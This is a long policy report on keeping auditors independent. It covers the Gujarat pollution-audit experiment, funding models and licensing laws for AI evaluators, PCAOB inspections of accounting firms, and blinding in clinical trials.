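The best evidence on replacing the auditee-pays model comes from factories in western India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit yearly emissions audits by auditors they hired and paid themselves. The scheme had safeguards. For example, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for false reports. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

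In 2009 Duflo, her colleagues and the state's pollution regulator began a two-year experiment with all 473 plants subject to this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | The researchers assign one at random |
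| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Back-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In year two, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely readings match the back-checks |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Of the auditors' readings, 73 per cent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

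The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. It didn't eliminate them, since auditors' particle readings still bunched suspiciously below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant under the new system than at one under the old, so the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms.

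Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28 per cent reduction in air and water pollutants, but water pollution accounted for most of the drop, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The worst polluters made nearly all the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also made the average difference larger. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

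The experiment cannot show which part of the new system worked. Every plant in the treatment group got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the comparison with the other plants measures their combined effect. Separating the effects of these three changes and the accuracy bonus, and seeing how they interact, would have required 16 groups, one for each combination. Each group would have had about 30 plants, too few for a reliable answer.

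The parts probably depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could accept a higher fee and still not take the readings. Back-checks would do less if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business. Only the bonus has some evidence of its own. Reported pollution jumped under the new system at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. But all the auditors working under that system became eligible at once, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the whole package.

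This became a practical problem when Gujarat adopted the reform in 2015. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator began assigning auditors at random and setting their fees, but had not introduced on-site back-checks by 2019. Gujarat was therefore running a version the experiment had never tested, and nobody knows how much of the 80 per cent improvement it kept. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the scheme but stayed with self-certification.

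A college that measures the same chimney ten days after a pollution auditor can expect a similar reading, but two competent AI evaluators may get different results because they wrote different tests. A back-check of an AI evaluation would therefore have to repeat the first evaluator's test on the same version of the model, which would catch false reporting but not a badly chosen test. Random assignment needs a decent number of interchangeable auditors, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the experiment. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors need time to learn about a client, as AI evaluators certainly do.

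### Other ways to pay for AI evaluation

Many AI evaluators already receive philanthropic grants as well as payments from developers. An evaluator funded by grants need not fear losing a developer's fee, but Koivula and Tlaie consider such funding too unpredictable and too small to support the amount of evaluation that governments and the public want. A grant also doesn't give the evaluator a right to access a developer's model.

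Government evaluators don't depend on developers for money, and some can draw on national security expertise. Their main weakness is that a new government can change their priorities or cut their budget. Kalkar and colleagues also cite salary caps as one reason to keep oversight of evaluators outside government. Governments rarely publish what they find, though Brundage and colleagues single out the UK AI Security Institute for sharing a relatively large but still limited amount. Unless the law requires developers to give access, a government institute has to ask for it, just as a private evaluator does.

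Insurers have a direct financial interest in an accurate verdict because they pay when things go wrong. As a precedent, Germany's TÜV inspection system grew out of an association that inspected and insured steam boilers, which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded in response to a boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865. Insurers can spread the cost of boiler explosions because they happen one at a time, but a failure in a widely used AI model could harm thousands of customers at once. An insurer also has no financial reason to care about losses above its policy limit. If it covers losses up to $1 billion, a $200 billion disaster costs it no more than a $2 billion one. Koivula and Tlaie add that strong liability laws would have to come first, since developers have little reason to insure against harm they would not have to pay for.

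Their own proposal is a pooled industry fund that would select and pay the assessors. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 levels. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to ease antitrust concerns about competitors pooling money.

The fund would protect an evaluator from any single developer, but not from all of them together. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to start the fund, and a company that disliked the results could stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still relies on Meta to add more money to the trust.

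British financial regulation has a compulsory version of auditee-pays. The Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank or other regulated firm to undergo a review by an independent expert, known as a skilled person. Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, but the firm always pays. The firm can't avoid the review by declining to pay for it, and when the authority makes the appointment, the firm can't shop around for a lenient reviewer. The model works only if the regulator has the power to order reviews and enough information to know when to order one. Kalkar and colleagues point out that lawmakers would have to define the threshold for ordering an AI review.

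In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues declined to recommend any payment model because there was little evidence on the alternatives. In November, Kalkar and colleagues proposed a detailed one.

### One evaluation under a fund administrator

Kalkar and colleagues propose that independent verification organizations (IVOs), which would be licensed or designated, check AI systems against stated criteria. An oversight body would decide which organizations qualify. A separately governed fund administrator would collect compulsory fees from AI companies, then choose and pay the IVO for each evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues sketch the example of an AI tutor for schools, and a more detailed hypothetical version shows how the parts would fit together.

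A company builds a maths tutor on another developer's frontier model, and the law requires an independent evaluation before schools can use the tutor. The company pays a fee in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much work the evaluation is likely to take. It may give technical advice on the request for proposals but has no vote on which evaluator is chosen.

Three IVOs bid, each with a plan that names the version of the tutor, the pupils who will use it, the tests and the evidence required. An allocation committee rejects a cheap bid from a team that has never worked with children. It then compares the costs of the other two and picks one, taking care not to favour the same IVO every time.

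The company can challenge an assignment only over a documented conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, so the committee dismisses its objection that the winner is known for being strict. A challenge would have succeeded if the company had shown that the lead evaluator owned shares in the maker of a rival tutor.

The frontier developer then refuses to share its records of how it tested the underlying model. An arbitration authority hears both sides and orders the developer to hand over most of them. The developer would gain little by withholding the rest, because the IVO could report that it lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion on some points.

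The administrator pays in three instalments: when the IVO has collected its data, when it delivers its evidence in a form that others can inspect, and when it submits its final assessment. The IVO reports that the tutor often accepts wrong answers from pupils who sound confident. The IVO is paid the same as for a clean report, and the administrator never sees the findings. The company disputes the result, so the administrator brings in a second IVO to review it. Kalkar and colleagues adapted this idea from the British skilled-person reviews. A protected reserve in the fund covers the cost of the review, and neither the company nor the first IVO can veto it. Parents and schools receive a public statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits.

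This design keeps much of what Duflo and colleagues tested in Gujarat, including central payment and some independent rechecking. It replaces random assignment with competitive bids. That makes sense when evaluators have different skills, but it gives the committee a lot of discretion. IVOs would have less reason to please developers but more reason to please the committee. The plan has no bonus for accuracy. Kalkar and colleagues reject extra pay for finding more failures because it would reward exaggeration. The Gujarat experiment avoided that problem by paying auditors for agreement with a second measurement, but AI evaluators don't yet have a second measurement that everyone would accept.

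The greatest weakness is that the oversight body, the fund administrator and the bodies that would certify individual evaluators either do not exist or have no mandate for this work, and that only legislation could make the fees compulsory. The process might also be too slow for frontier models. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading lab's model releases at about two months, so a round of bidding, an objection and a dispute over access could easily last longer than the model stays current.

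## Inspection and licensing of auditors

Since Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, American accounting has had the kind of oversight body that Kalkar and colleagues want for AI. Until then, the big accounting firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review about a month after Enron filed for bankruptcy. The Act replaced these reviews with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that answers to the SEC.

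### How the PCAOB works

An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it may audit a company listed in the United States. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones once every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Its staff choose which audits to review, mostly ones that look risky plus some at random, and read selected parts of the files without redoing the audit.

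Audit firms aren't supposed to know in advance which of their audits the PCAOB will inspect. KPMG's US firm found out by hiring PCAOB staff, who brought confidential lists of planned inspections and obtained more from a contact still at the board. Partners then revised the files on those audits. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the lists and over cheating on training exams.

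A finding in Part I.A of an inspection report means that the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been correct. Firms see a draft report and have 30 days to contest it (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, 2026). Criticisms of a firm's quality control stay confidential unless the firm fails to deal with them within 12 months. In March, the PCAOB published withheld parts of one report because the firm had failed to do so (PCAOB, 2026).

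The board can fine firms and individuals, bar accountants from auditing public companies and revoke a firm's registration. In 2024 it imposed its largest fine so far, $25 million, on KPMG's Dutch firm for widespread cheating on exams.

A compulsory levy on public companies and broker-dealers pays for nearly all of this, so an audit firm cannot cut its inspector's funding. But the SEC can, because it approves the board's budget and appoints its members.

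### The 2025 results and the attempt to abolish the board

The Big Four (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) audit the companies that make up about 80 per cent of the US stock market by value. Their combined deficiency rate has changed a lot in six years.

| Year of inspection | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected Big Four audits with a Part I.A finding | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

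*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026) gives the 2025 deficiency rates: 5 per cent at Deloitte and Ernst & Young (EY), 9 per cent at PwC and 13 per cent at KPMG. BDO and Grant Thornton, the other two firms in the group of six, were at 34 and 33 per cent. PwC's rate represents six of 64 audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Auditors of brokerage firms did far worse, with inspectors finding fault in 66 per cent of the audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

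These results came during a bad period for the board. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. Canadian Accountant reported a 9 per cent budget cut, a staff reduction of about 5 per cent, and an 18.4 per cent fall in the levy, to $306 million. In July 2026 a law firm told its clients there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

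The post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog is sceptical of the improvement. If nothing had changed between 2024 and 2025, the Big Four's combined rate would fall that far by chance only about once in 14,000 times. EY's rate was 37 per cent in 2023. The PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's smaller improvement but did not explain this one. The report dates are also odd, since all four reports were dated the same day in 2025 but were spread over nine weeks in 2026, with EY's last. The post suggests that the board may have dropped some findings after firms objected, but concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process.

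The earlier figures partly support both sides. A rate of 8 per cent is less surprising given that it was 12 per cent in 2020. But the rate more than doubled by 2022, when a board that had promised to be stricter took over, and audits are unlikely to have become twice as bad in two years. The rate depends on how strict the inspectors are, which audits they pick and how good the audits are, and outsiders cannot separate these effects. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the audit industry's Center for Audit Quality, also cautions against treating the findings as a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

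### Does inspection improve audits?

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) provides better evidence. It compared foreign companies listed in the United States by whether their auditors were in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and had clients with fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

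China was among the countries that refused inspections. Inspectors got full access there only in 2022, and they found Part I.A deficiencies in all four audits they examined at KPMG Huazhen and in three of four at PwC in Hong Kong. The sample was only eight audits, chosen partly for their risk, but the deficiency rates were far above those of the same networks' US firms.

Investors seem to value inspection as well. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to earnings news after the PCAOB began inspecting companies' auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. The published reports may matter less than the inspections. In *Auditing the Auditors* (2010), Lennox and Pittman found that companies tended to drop auditors that received bad peer reviews under the old system, but did not react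 to PCAOB reports in the same way. A likely reason is that the board keeps its criticisms of quality control confidential.

### Wirecard and reasonable assurance

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the country's main share index in 2018. EY had approved its accounts every year for about a decade, although Financial Times journalists had been questioning them since 2015. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion it had supposedly held in trust accounts in Asia, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee and had not confirmed the balance directly with the Singapore bank named in them.

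Standards were already in place, since asking a bank to confirm a balance is a routine audit step. Germany also had an inspector of auditors, APAS. In 2023, long after the money was gone, APAS fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients. By then the head of APAS, who admitted to trading Wirecard shares while the agency was examining EY's work on the company, had left his post.

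A properly conducted audit can still miss fraud, because auditors offer only "reasonable assurance". Auditing standards define this as a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one large enough to affect investors' decisions. Auditors often begin with a threshold of about 5 per cent of pre-tax profit. At a company that earns $200 million before tax, that is $10 million, so an auditor could miss a $3 million theft by a manager without having done anything wrong. Auditors also test samples, and good forgeries can fool them. None of this excuses EY, because €1.9 billion was far above any plausible threshold.

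Most people expect more than reasonable assurance, and accountants call the difference the expectation gap. Porter's *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993) tried to measure it in New Zealand. It attributed about a third of the gap to expectations that no auditor could reasonably meet, half to duties that the public could fairly expect but existing standards did not require, and 16 per cent to auditors failing to meet those standards. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey of about 1,900 frauds by employees and managers, external auditors were the first to detect 3 per cent, while tips exposed 43 per cent. Many of the frauds were too small for an audit to catch.

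The gap is probably wider for AI, because evaluators have no agreed phrase for how much confidence a reader should take from their work. A reader may think a sentence in a system card means that outsiders found the model safe, when those outsiders spent eight days testing one kind of misuse. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to state how much confidence an audit supports. At the lowest level, which they consider the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only the highest level could rule out serious deception by the company, and the top two are not yet feasible.

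### Accreditation

In much of industry, accreditation serves some of the same purposes as the PCAOB's oversight of auditors. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) defines accreditation as an assessment of whether an organisation that checks others is competent and follows national and international standards. An official body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, usually carries out the assessment.

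The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how a company should manage its AI work, for example by assigning responsibilities and assessing risks. A certification body audits the company against that standard and issues a certificate. ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for certification bodies, and accreditors can use it to decide which bodies are fit to issue certificates. It builds on the older, general standard ISO/IEC 17021-1, which forbids certification bodies from selling advice on the kind of management system they certify, much like the ban on self-review in auditing.

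These certificates cover a company's procedures, not its models. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025, before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, but it does not indicate whether a particular Claude model could help someone build a weapon. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, is closer to what AI evaluators do, but it requires a laboratory to show that its methods are valid, which is the hard part of AI evaluation.

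The company seeking a certificate pays the certification body. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm that sells such certificates, argues in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that paid certifiers will always look partial and therefore need accreditors above them. An accreditor can withdraw a certifier's accreditation, but the certifier still wants to keep its client. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts, who broadly supported accreditation for AI but disagreed about who should provide it.

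### Licensing AI evaluators

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

In the inspections Kalkar and colleagues describe, an oversight body would re-examine some of an IVO's evaluations at random, some because the stakes were high, and some because of credible complaints. If it found an IVO's conclusions unsupported, the IVO would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. Serious or repeated failures would stop the IVO from getting new work. Where possible, testers would also hide simulated cases in evaluators' normal workload, so that nobody could prepare for them as KPMG's partners did. Keeping the oversight body outside government might not shield it from politics, since the PCAOB's formal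 status outside government did not protect it from the SEC.

No US state has gone this far. California came closest in September 2026 with two laws.

The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to draw up criteria for designating IVOs. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an IVO has "no operational or management dependence on the party being assessed" and reaches its conclusions free of that party's control. Accenture might struggle to satisfy a strict reading of this provision. The bill keeps the auditee-pays model, since an IVO may take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", provided that the payment does not depend on the result.

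Under SB 813, no one has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in California, and the California State Senate press release on its signing calls the framework voluntary. Other measures, such as Illinois SB 315 and the proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act, address compulsory audits.

An early draft gave developers a strong reason to volunteer. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, as the drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. Legislators dropped this presumption, and an audit that follows a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This gives developers less incentive to volunteer, but it also makes it harder for them to gain protection by hiring a lenient IVO.

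The companion law, AB 1405, has more force. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) disqualifies an auditor with any interest or relationship "that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence or objectivity". Auditors may not evaluate their own work, including anything they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the client. But an audit is covered only if it assesses controls or processes needed to comply with state law, so a voluntary test of a model's hacking ability would probably not be covered.

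AB 1405 restricts moves from developer to auditor more than moves from auditor to developer, almost the opposite of Sarbanes-Oxley. Someone who had material responsibility at the developer for the matter under audit must wait 12 months before auditing it, which US accounting law does not require. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit, but they can take one the day after it ends. Earlier drafts would have made them wait a year. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead, which should make it easy for the big accounting firms to enter the market.

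Connecticut's pilot programme runs from October 2027 to March 2031, and the state may approve up to five IVOs. Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026, HB 5222) requires each applicant to submit "policies to ensure independence and transparency and to avoid conflicts of interest", but leaves the content of those policies to the applicant. More worryingly, each applicant also proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk. Unless the state rejects lax proposals, developers could look for the IVO with the easiest definition, much as banks looked for the most generous rating agency. The state can revoke an IVO's approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm that the IVO claimed to check for and the IVO's methods were to blame.

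Ohio's HB 628, still a bill, would create an IVO licence and an advisory council in the attorney general's office, according to Maisva's *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues summarise its test as "independence from the AI industry". Taken literally, that is stricter than California's test, which concerns ties to the company being assessed. Ohio's test could exclude an evaluator whose income comes from that company's rivals. An IVO could lose its licence if its independence were compromised or its methods became obsolete.

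None of the three enacted laws requires regular inspection of evaluators' work, so a careless evaluator could keep its status for years if nobody complains. California's agency may investigate an auditor registered under AB 1405 after someone reports misconduct, and IVOs in both states must file annual reports.

### Can licensing come before standards?

Opponents of AB 1405 argued that it was too early to license AI auditors. A PCAOB inspector can compare an audit file with detailed auditing standards, but few comparable standards exist for AI evaluation. The California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" and warned that a registry without clear standards "will promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* records the Business Software Alliance's milder point that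 the industry is still developing and audits are costly.

Evaluators agree that the standards are missing. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that the field is "still the Wild West". Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote Kalkar and colleagues' proposal and also runs an evaluation company, said she has to help every client define what a good result is.

If an inspector examined the hypothetical evaluator with 30 short hacking puzzles and ten long intrusions today, they could find out whether a grader owned shares in the developer, whether anyone on the team knew how to break into a network, and whether the graders had changed their definition of success after seeing the scores. Dropping the intrusions was the more serious flaw, but the inspector would have no accepted standard for judging whether the 30 puzzles alone were an adequate test, so a licence might make the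 weak test look better than it was.

Kalkar and colleagues reply that an oversight body can now check technical expertise, knowledge of the relevant field and quality management, and can require validated methods as researchers develop them. Conflicts of interest are the easiest to check, because share registers, contracts and employment records already exist. Competence is harder to check. The people Groves and colleagues interviewed agreed that an evaluator needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but did not agree on how much of each is needed or how to apply them. Brown complained that clients cannot tell who can do the work, since impressive LinkedIn profiles prove very little.

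The history of accounting partly supports licensing early. New York began licensing public accountants in 1896, about four decades before the profession had even a roughly agreed set of accounting principles. Licensing created a profession that could later write and enforce those principles. But in the meantime, companies published misleading accounts in the 1920s, and in 1928 a licensed accountant's signature often gave investors very little assurance.

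Kalkar and colleagues would reduce that danger by limiting what each designation covers. An IVO approved to evaluate AI tutors would not automatically be allowed to test a model's ability to attack company networks. Any IVO would also have to tell its readers when no reliable method exists for answering the question it has been asked.

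## Blinding in clinical trials and the evidence that it matters

The accounting rules described so far mostly govern who may audit a company and who pays the auditors. Clinical trials, which drug companies often pay for themselves, rely more on blinding, which keeps patients and staff from knowing who received which treatment. Benjamin Franklin is often credited with inventing the technique, according to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials. He showed that mesmerism, a popular 18th-century healing method, was a sham by blindfolding people so that they could not tell when he was applying it.

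### One trial, step by step

Suppose a company tests a new pill for knee arthritis on 200 patients. Half take the pill and half take a placebo, an inactive copy. After three months, an examiner decides whether each patient's knee has improved.

A statistician first has a computer produce a random list of 200 assignments. Randomisation makes the two groups similar on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. Without it, doctors might give the pill to the patients they expect to do well, which is one form of selection bias. Alternating between treatments is not random, because anyone can work out which comes next.

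Even a random list can be partly predictable. Statisticians often randomise in blocks to keep the groups equal in size. In a block of four, with two patients on each treatment, a doctor who learns that the first two got the pill knows that the next two will get the placebo. Larger blocks, or blocks of varying size, make assignments harder to predict. The CONSORT guide cites a study of 179 unblinded trials that linked small blocks to subversion of the assignments.

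Allocation concealment keeps the doctor who enrols patients from learning each patient's assignment until that patient's enrolment is final. A doctor who could see that the placebo was next might hold back a promising patient until the drug came up, which would bring back selection bias despite the random list. For the same reason, the person who made the list should not enrol patients. Many trials use a central computer or a pharmacy to make the assignments. Others use sealed envelopes, which need more care because people can hold them up to the light. One trial lined its envelopes with foil and put carbon paper inside, so that writing the patient's name on the envelope also marked the card. The researchers also filmed the sealed envelopes, and a colleague later checked the tapes.

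Allocation concealment is possible in any trial, even one that compares surgery with physiotherapy, because it only has to last until the patient has joined. Blinding protects the trial after that point, but it is sometimes impossible.

In the knee trial, blinding depends first on the placebo, which has to look, smell and taste like the pill. *Methods of Blinding in Reports of Randomized Controlled Trials Assessing Pharmacologic Treatments* mentions a trial of zinc for the common cold in which the taste revealed the treatment. If a trial compares a pill with an injection, every patient can receive both, one of them a dummy. Packs should carry only the patient's number and the treatment period, according to ICH E9, international guidance on trial statistics that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has adopted. If every pack of the real pill were marked A, one slip could reveal the treatment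 of all 100 patients taking it.

Several groups of people could still bias the result if they knew who was taking the pill.

| Role | What someone who knew the treatment might do |
|---|---|
| Participants | Report less pain because they expect the pill to work, seek other treatment, or drop out on learning that they have the placebo |
| Clinicians | Give one group more attention or extra medicines |
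| Data collectors | Repeat a disappointing measurement, or encourage some patients more during a walking test |
| Outcome assessors | Give borderline patients on the pill the benefit of the doubt |
| Data analysts | Pick the time point or outcome that favours the pill, or find reasons to exclude patients who did badly |

Performance bias occurs when the two groups in a trial behave differently or receive different care, and detection bias occurs when assessors measure or judge the groups' outcomes differently. Blinding the participants can prevent both, because patients who rate their own pain are also assessing the outcome. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* warns that no statistical technique can reliably remove these biases afterwards.

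Many trials cannot blind everyone. A surgeon knows which operation she performed, for example, but an assessor in another hospital can still judge her patients' X-rays without seeing their names or treatments. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) examined 258 late-stage trials published in four leading medical journals in 2010. Only 41 per cent were described as double-blind. In the rest, at least some patients or medical staff knew the treatment.

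### Breaking the blind in an emergency

The blind normally lasts until staff have finished checking the data. But if a patient in the knee trial collapses, the hospital may need to know what she has been taking. ICH E9 limits unblinding of a single patient to cases where her doctor considers the information essential to her care. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the trial's doctors should be ready from the first day to unblind a patient without delay. They should also promptly record any early unblinding, even an accidental one, and explain it to the company or institution sponsoring the trial.

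In two trials of etrasimod, a drug for ulcerative colitis, a web-based system held the treatment codes and bottle numbers. The local investigator alone decided whether an emergency justified looking up a patient's treatment, and the sponsor had to be told within 24 hours. Investigators looked up the treatments of four patients across the two trials. The system could reveal one patient's treatment at a time, so all other patients' treatments stayed hidden. An outside data monitoring committee may also see unblinded results while a trial is running, but it keeps them from the trial team.

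### What "double-blind" means and what the rules require

ICH E9 defines a double-blind trial as one in which neither the patients nor any staff involved in treating or evaluating them know which treatment each patient receives. In practice, researchers use the term loosely. In a survey covering 200 trials labelled double-blind, researchers reported 18 different combinations of blinded groups. In about one trial in five, participants, healthcare providers or data collectors knew the treatment. The CONSORT guide therefore asks researchers to name each group that was blinded instead of relying on the label.

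ICH E9, which guides drug companies on trial design as well as reporting, calls double-blinding the best approach. It says most controlled trials supporting a new drug should use both blinding and randomisation. If double-blinding is not feasible, designers should consider a single-blind trial before an open one. Even in an open trial, staff who do not treat the patients and do not know their treatments should assess the outcomes. The protocol, or trial plan, should give the reasons for the degree of blinding.

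Under ICH E6(R3), which covers the conduct of trials, sponsors should label drugs and placebos in a way that protects the blind (*Final ICH E6(R3) Guideline on GCP released*). They should also define and document who may see unblinded information, according to the extracts in ACRO's *Safeguard Blinding in Data Governance* (2025). The main part of the guideline took effect in the European Union in July 2025, and the FDA (2025) issued it as final guidance that September.

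The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, a 30-item checklist, covers only what researchers should report when they publish a trial, so an unblinded trial can comply fully by reporting that it was unblinded. Many reports leave this information out. In a review of 622 trials in leading anaesthesiology journals, only 14 per cent of the reports stated explicitly whether participants, healthcare providers and data collectors were each blinded.

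### Do unblinded assessors reach different verdicts?

Studies of blinding usually measure its effect with odds ratios. Suppose blinded examiners in the knee trial find no improvement in 50 of the 100 patients on placebo and 40 of the 100 on the pill. The odds of failure are 50 to 50, or 1, on placebo and 40 to 60, or 0.67, on the pill. Dividing the pill's odds by the placebo's gives an odds ratio of 0.67. A lower ratio would make the pill look more effective.

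Now suppose examiners who know the treatments count ten borderline patients on the pill as successes instead of failures. Failures on the pill fall to 30, and the odds ratio falls to 0.43. Dividing this unblinded odds ratio by the blinded one gives 0.64. Knowing the treatments changed the verdict on only 5 per cent of the patients, but it doubled the pill's apparent advantage from 10 percentage points to 20.

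*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, by Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), found that same ratio of 0.64 on average. It covered 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which both blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same yes-or-no outcome. Most outcomes required judgement, such as whether a wound had healed. The unblinded assessors made the treatment look better in 15 of the 21 trials. On average they exaggerated the odds ratio by 36 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio, 0.43 to 0.96).

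In a typical trial, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on about 78 per cent of patients, but their disagreements favoured the experimental treatment. Unblinded assessors recorded 35 per cent fewer failures than blinded ones among patients on the experimental treatment, but only 18 per cent fewer among the controls. In the median trial, reclassifying 3 per cent of the patients would have removed the bias. High agreement between assessors is therefore poor evidence that a trial is free of bias.

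In this design, both assessors see the same patients, so differences between trials can't explain the result. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) reported similar findings from this kind of comparison for continuous and time-to-event outcomes.

Few trials use two sets of assessors, so most other research compares different trials of the same treatment. The BRANDO study, *Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates* (2012), pooled data from seven earlier projects of this kind. Trials that were not clearly double-blind exaggerated odds ratios by an average of 13 per cent (a ratio of 0.87, with an interval of 0.79 to 0.96). The bias came mainly from trials with subjective outcomes, with little sign of it for objective outcomes such as death.

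The MetaBLIND study, however, found no clear average effect of blinding for any role, although its researchers had expected to confirm that blinding matters. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, which are studies that combine trials of the same question. They separated the roles that "double-blind" groups together, and wrote to some of the trials' authors when a publication did not make clear who had been blinded.

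| Who knew the treatment | How the trials measured the outcome | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Patients' own reports | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Blinded assessors' judgements | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Clinicians | Clinicians' decisions, such as readmission to hospital | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
| Clinicians | Judgements by blinded assessors or patients | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
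| Outcome assessors | Subjective judgements | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because their estimates are imprecise. MetaBLIND's interval for patients who report their own outcomes includes both a large exaggeration and a large effect in the other direction. Its interval for outcome assessors is narrower and excludes an average exaggeration of 36 per cent. But the interval in Hróbjartsson and colleagues' study is also wide, and it overlaps with those for BRANDO and for MetaBLIND's outcome assessors between 0.86 and 0.96. An average exaggeration of 4 to 14 per cent would therefore fit all three studies, although they did not measure quite the same thing.

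Comparisons between trials can also mislead because trials that lack blinding often have other weaknesses, and researchers may attribute the resulting bias to the lack of blinding. In the MetaBLIND data, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of adequate allocation concealment. This confounding may have inflated the BRANDO estimate.

One BRANDO result supports this suspicion, because poor allocation concealment also seemed to cause more bias when outcomes were subjective. In theory, the type of outcome shouldn't matter, since concealment affects who enters each group, before anyone judges an outcome. Moustgaard and colleagues regard such findings as a reason for caution about the whole method, including their own use of it.

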